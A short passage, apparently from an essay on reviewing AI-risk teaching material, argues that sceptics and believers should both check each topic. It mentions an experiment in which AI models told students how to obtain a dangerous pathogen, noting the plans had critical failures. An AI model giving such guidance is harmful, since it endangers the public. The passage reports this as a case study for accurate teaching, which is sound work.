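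Disagreement can also make the material more accurate. One person who planned to use the Atlas's chapter on risks watched a talk based on it. He thought the talk was good, but pointed out that the speaker had described an experiment in which AI models told students how to obtain a dangerous pathogen and had not mentioned that the plans contained critical failures. WHO had an expert group check that its guide would suit different cultures, and a machine learning version should have both sceptics and believers check each topic before lecturers use it.
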